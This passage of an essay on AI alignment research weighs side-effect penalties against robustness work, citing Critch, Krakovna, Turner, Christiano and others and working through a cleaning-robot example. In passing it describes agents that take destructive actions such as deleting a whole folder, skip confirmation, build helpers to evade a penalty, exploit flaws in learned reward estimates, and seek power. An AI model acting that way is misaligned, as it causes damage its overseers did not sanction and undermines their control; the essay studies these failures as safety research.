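Critch's calculation about repeated operations also applies to side effects. His examples include a company deploying a system where it may have important side effects, and two AI systems interacting in a way that harms others. For a 55% chance of avoiding disaster over a million operations, each one has to be about 99.99994% safe, which allows one failure in about 1.7 million. This assumes that the operations are independent (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). One failure in 100,000 would be excellent for most products, but over a million operations we would expect ten disasters, and the chance of avoiding them all would be less than 0.005%.

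The operations may not be independent. If a million copies of the same system share a flaw, they might all fail under the same conditions and otherwise all be safe. The chance of avoiding disaster would then be higher than 55%, but many copies could fail at once.

The same reasoning applies to harm that accumulates, such as pollution. To keep the total below 100 units over a million operations, the average must stay below 0.0001 units per operation. (Critch gives a limit of 0.00001 units, which is ten times stricter than his example requires.) A hard limit on the impact of each operation could easily be too loose. If it were 0.001 units, every operation could comply and the total could still reach 1,000 units.

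This is a good reason to care about small side effects, but also about robustness. Suppose a company tests a system 1,000 times without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million operations. To be as confident that the rate is no higher than one in 1.7 million, it would need about 5 million tests without a failure. Even then, it would know little about the system's safety under different conditions. Critch's arithmetic is therefore not a reason to rank side-effect work above robustness.

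### Catastrophes as side effects

Krakovna argued in the AXRP interview that many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI can be seen as side effects. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. She calls side-effect research "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, and a machine might not do exactly what people want, but a general rule such as having a low impact might still stop it from destroying everything else. She also thinks a separate low-impact term, even one learned from human preferences, could make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

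Classifying a catastrophe as a side effect does not show that a penalty would prevent it. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per paperclip and loses a billion points for ruining the Earth. It would still ruin the Earth if doing so let it make more than a billion extra paperclips. Armstrong's cap on the task score avoids this failure, but a capable agent might still build a helper whose actions the penalty does not count.

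Developers would also have to use the penalty, and Turner's worry that a single firm might allow too much impact applies here. In his 2019 list of objections to his own field, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he also notes that computing the penalty and training with it may take extra time and money, which gives competing developers a reason to leave it out.

Turner quotes a more fundamental objection from Christiano, who argues that the worst outcomes may not involve an unusually large impact. Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated until people no longer understand it well enough to steer it. People would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements, predict problems and improve their institutions. These are all large effects, and he asks in what sense the terrible outcomes have a larger objective impact than the intended ones.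 Low impact would be the right aim if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and was worried about doing so by accident. Christiano considers this scenario coherent but unlikely.

Matthew Barnett gives a partial answer in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*. He accepts that a low-impact system might be unable to compete with systems that have no impact penalty, but he suggests two ways to use a penalty temporarily. Developers could apply it only during training and testing, when they know least about what a system will do. Or they could start with a strong penalty and reduce it as the system gathers evidence about what people want, so that the system might begin by washing clothes and dishes and only much later run a company.

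Temporary penalties avoid some of the commercial pressure because the finished product doesn't have to include them. They also don't require a permanent agreement among developers. But reducing the penalty is safe only if the system's growing confidence is justified. A system that has learned what people want in the home may be confidently wrong about what they want from a company.

Researchers also disagree about whether the field is worth pursuing. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research, partly because other researchers he trusted were excited about it, even though he thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment. By 2020, Turner was not very excited about using impact penalties to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research more for clarifying ideas such as impact and power, and he counted the theory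 of why agents seek power among its benefits.

Barnett also lists this kind of clarification as a benefit. This benefit does not depend on any developer using a penalty, so the objections about competition do not affect it. Barnett considers the objection that nothing gives the concept of impact priority over others, and replies that it focuses attention on avoiding catastrophes and that research on it has made demonstrable progress. These are reasons to study impact, but they do little to support the ranking because they do not show that robustness research would clarify less.

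### When the penalty itself is wrong in a new place

Christiano's main argument for robustness research is that it examines whether a property seen in training will persist afterwards. Low impact is one such property. If an agent has to learn its impact penalty, the penalty can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as can the agent's other abilities.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna recalls an example of Armstrong's in which an agent passing a swimming pool may knock a bucket of water into it. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they will if it is some special kind. Armstrong's point is that an impact measure needs information about human preferences. With some invented numbers, the example also shows what happens when that information comes from the wrong source.

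Suppose a cleaning robot learned its penalty at public pools, where every bucket held tap water. It estimates the loss from a spill at 0.1 points, for the trouble of refilling the bucket. It then starts work at a hospital's therapy pool, where the bucket holds a concentrated chemical. A spill there would close the pool for a week, a true loss of 50 points. Taking the direct route instead of going around the bucket saves time worth 2 points.

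| Penalty weight λ | Direct route, learned estimate | Direct route, correct estimate | Way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | −48 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | −498 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.5 | −1,248 | 0 |

With the correct estimate, the robot would go around at any of these weights. With the learned estimate, it knocks the bucket into the pool at any weight below 20. Raising the weight to 25 prevents this spill but also stops the robot from doing harmless work. If moving a chair to clean under it has an estimated loss of 0.1 and is worth 2 points, the robot will no longer move the chair.

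The penalty failed because the robot estimated the loss incorrectly, not because the baseline was wrong or the robot was looking for a loophole. With better robustness, the robot might learn from more varied surroundings and estimate the loss correctly, or it might notice that the bucket is unlike those it has seen and become more cautious.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside list the second approach, which they call anomaly detection, among research problems relevant to existential risk. A system that detects something unfamiliar could ask a person to review it or fall back on a conservative policy. The robot would lose 2 points each time it went around an unfamiliar bucket but avoid losing 50 when the bucket was dangerous, so the caution would be worthwhile if more than one unfamiliar bucket in 25 was dangerous. Anomaly detection wouldn't help if the dangerous bucket looked exactly like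 the ones at the public pools.

Critch and Krueger themselves warn that safety techniques which work on present systems but fail to generalise could create a false sense of security. Agents already show similar failures. Kovalenko and Redchych's agent asked for confirmation before destructive actions in an office but often failed to do so in a shop. Their model was small, but *The Memory Trap* (2026), which describes how language agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions, evaluates much larger ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

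This dependence has limits. A sandbox that blocks access to a folder works without estimating the folder's value, so it doesn't need the agent to generalise well. Robustness also can't replace side-effect research, because an agent that reliably pursues an incomplete reward will still cause damage that the reward doesn't penalise, such as breaking a vase in any room where one is in its way.

Some improvements in reliability could make side effects worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language-model agents that keep repeating an action they have just seen fail, and tests ways to stop the repetition. It warns that an agent which keeps trying new actions after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck. This warning is not an experimental result, but it is plausible. An agent that cannot delete a file with one command may find another command that deletes the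 whole folder.

### Other researchers' rankings

Rohin Shah disputed part of Critch's ordering in two comments on the post. The first applies Critch's own standard of whether research helps society make and meet demands on AI developers. Shah expects most such demands to ask that AI systems have some property, such as not deceiving people into thinking they are human. Developers would first work out which behaviours count as deception and train the system to avoid them. They would then need robustness research to ensure that the system does so in every situation. Shah considers this combination one of the best ways to meet the demands, so by Critch's standard robustness would deserve more than 1 out of 10.

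The second comment is a draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah understands Critch to believe that commercial incentives will mostly take care of robustness and preference learning, and that governance will be much harder. He disagrees with at least that ranking. He had earlier estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures in which AI systems try to do the wrong thing, assuming no special effort by people concerned with the long-term future. He put the figure no higher mainly because he thought existing incentives were strong. He therefore suggests that he and Critch may agree about incentives and differ mainly over governance, about which he is much more optimistic. Neither comment compares robustness with side-effect work.

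In their list of research areas, Hendrycks and Woodside rate each area from 1 to 3 for importance, neglect and tractability (how feasible progress is). The area closest to impact regularization is power-averseness, which aims to stop models from gaining more power than they need and includes penalties on power.

| Research area | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
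| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

These ratings support the argument from neglect but not the claim that robustness matters less. Power-averseness and adversarial robustness are equally important and equally tractable on this list, and power-averseness ranks higher only because fewer people work on it. The comparison with Critch is inexact because he scored out-of-distribution robustness and side effects of every kind.

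The therapy pool illustrates one reason Hendrycks and Woodside value adversarial robustness. They expect some AI systems to pursue goals set by another system's learned estimate of human values. If that estimate has weaknesses, a system trying to score well will exploit them. The pool robot made its mistake without searching for errors in its penalty, and a system that did search would find more.

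They also chose areas where research would add little to general capabilities. They report that most methods for making image systems resist attacks do not improve performance on ordinary images, and that training against attacks greatly reduces that performance. Such methods seem unlikely to speed up AI development in general, though they could lead to the earlier release of a product that was waiting for better security.

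By contrast, Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that power-averseness could make models less valuable, especially in war, and they ask what military would want it unless countries coordinated. This lack of demand helps explain why the area is neglected, but it also makes it less likely that anyone would use the results.
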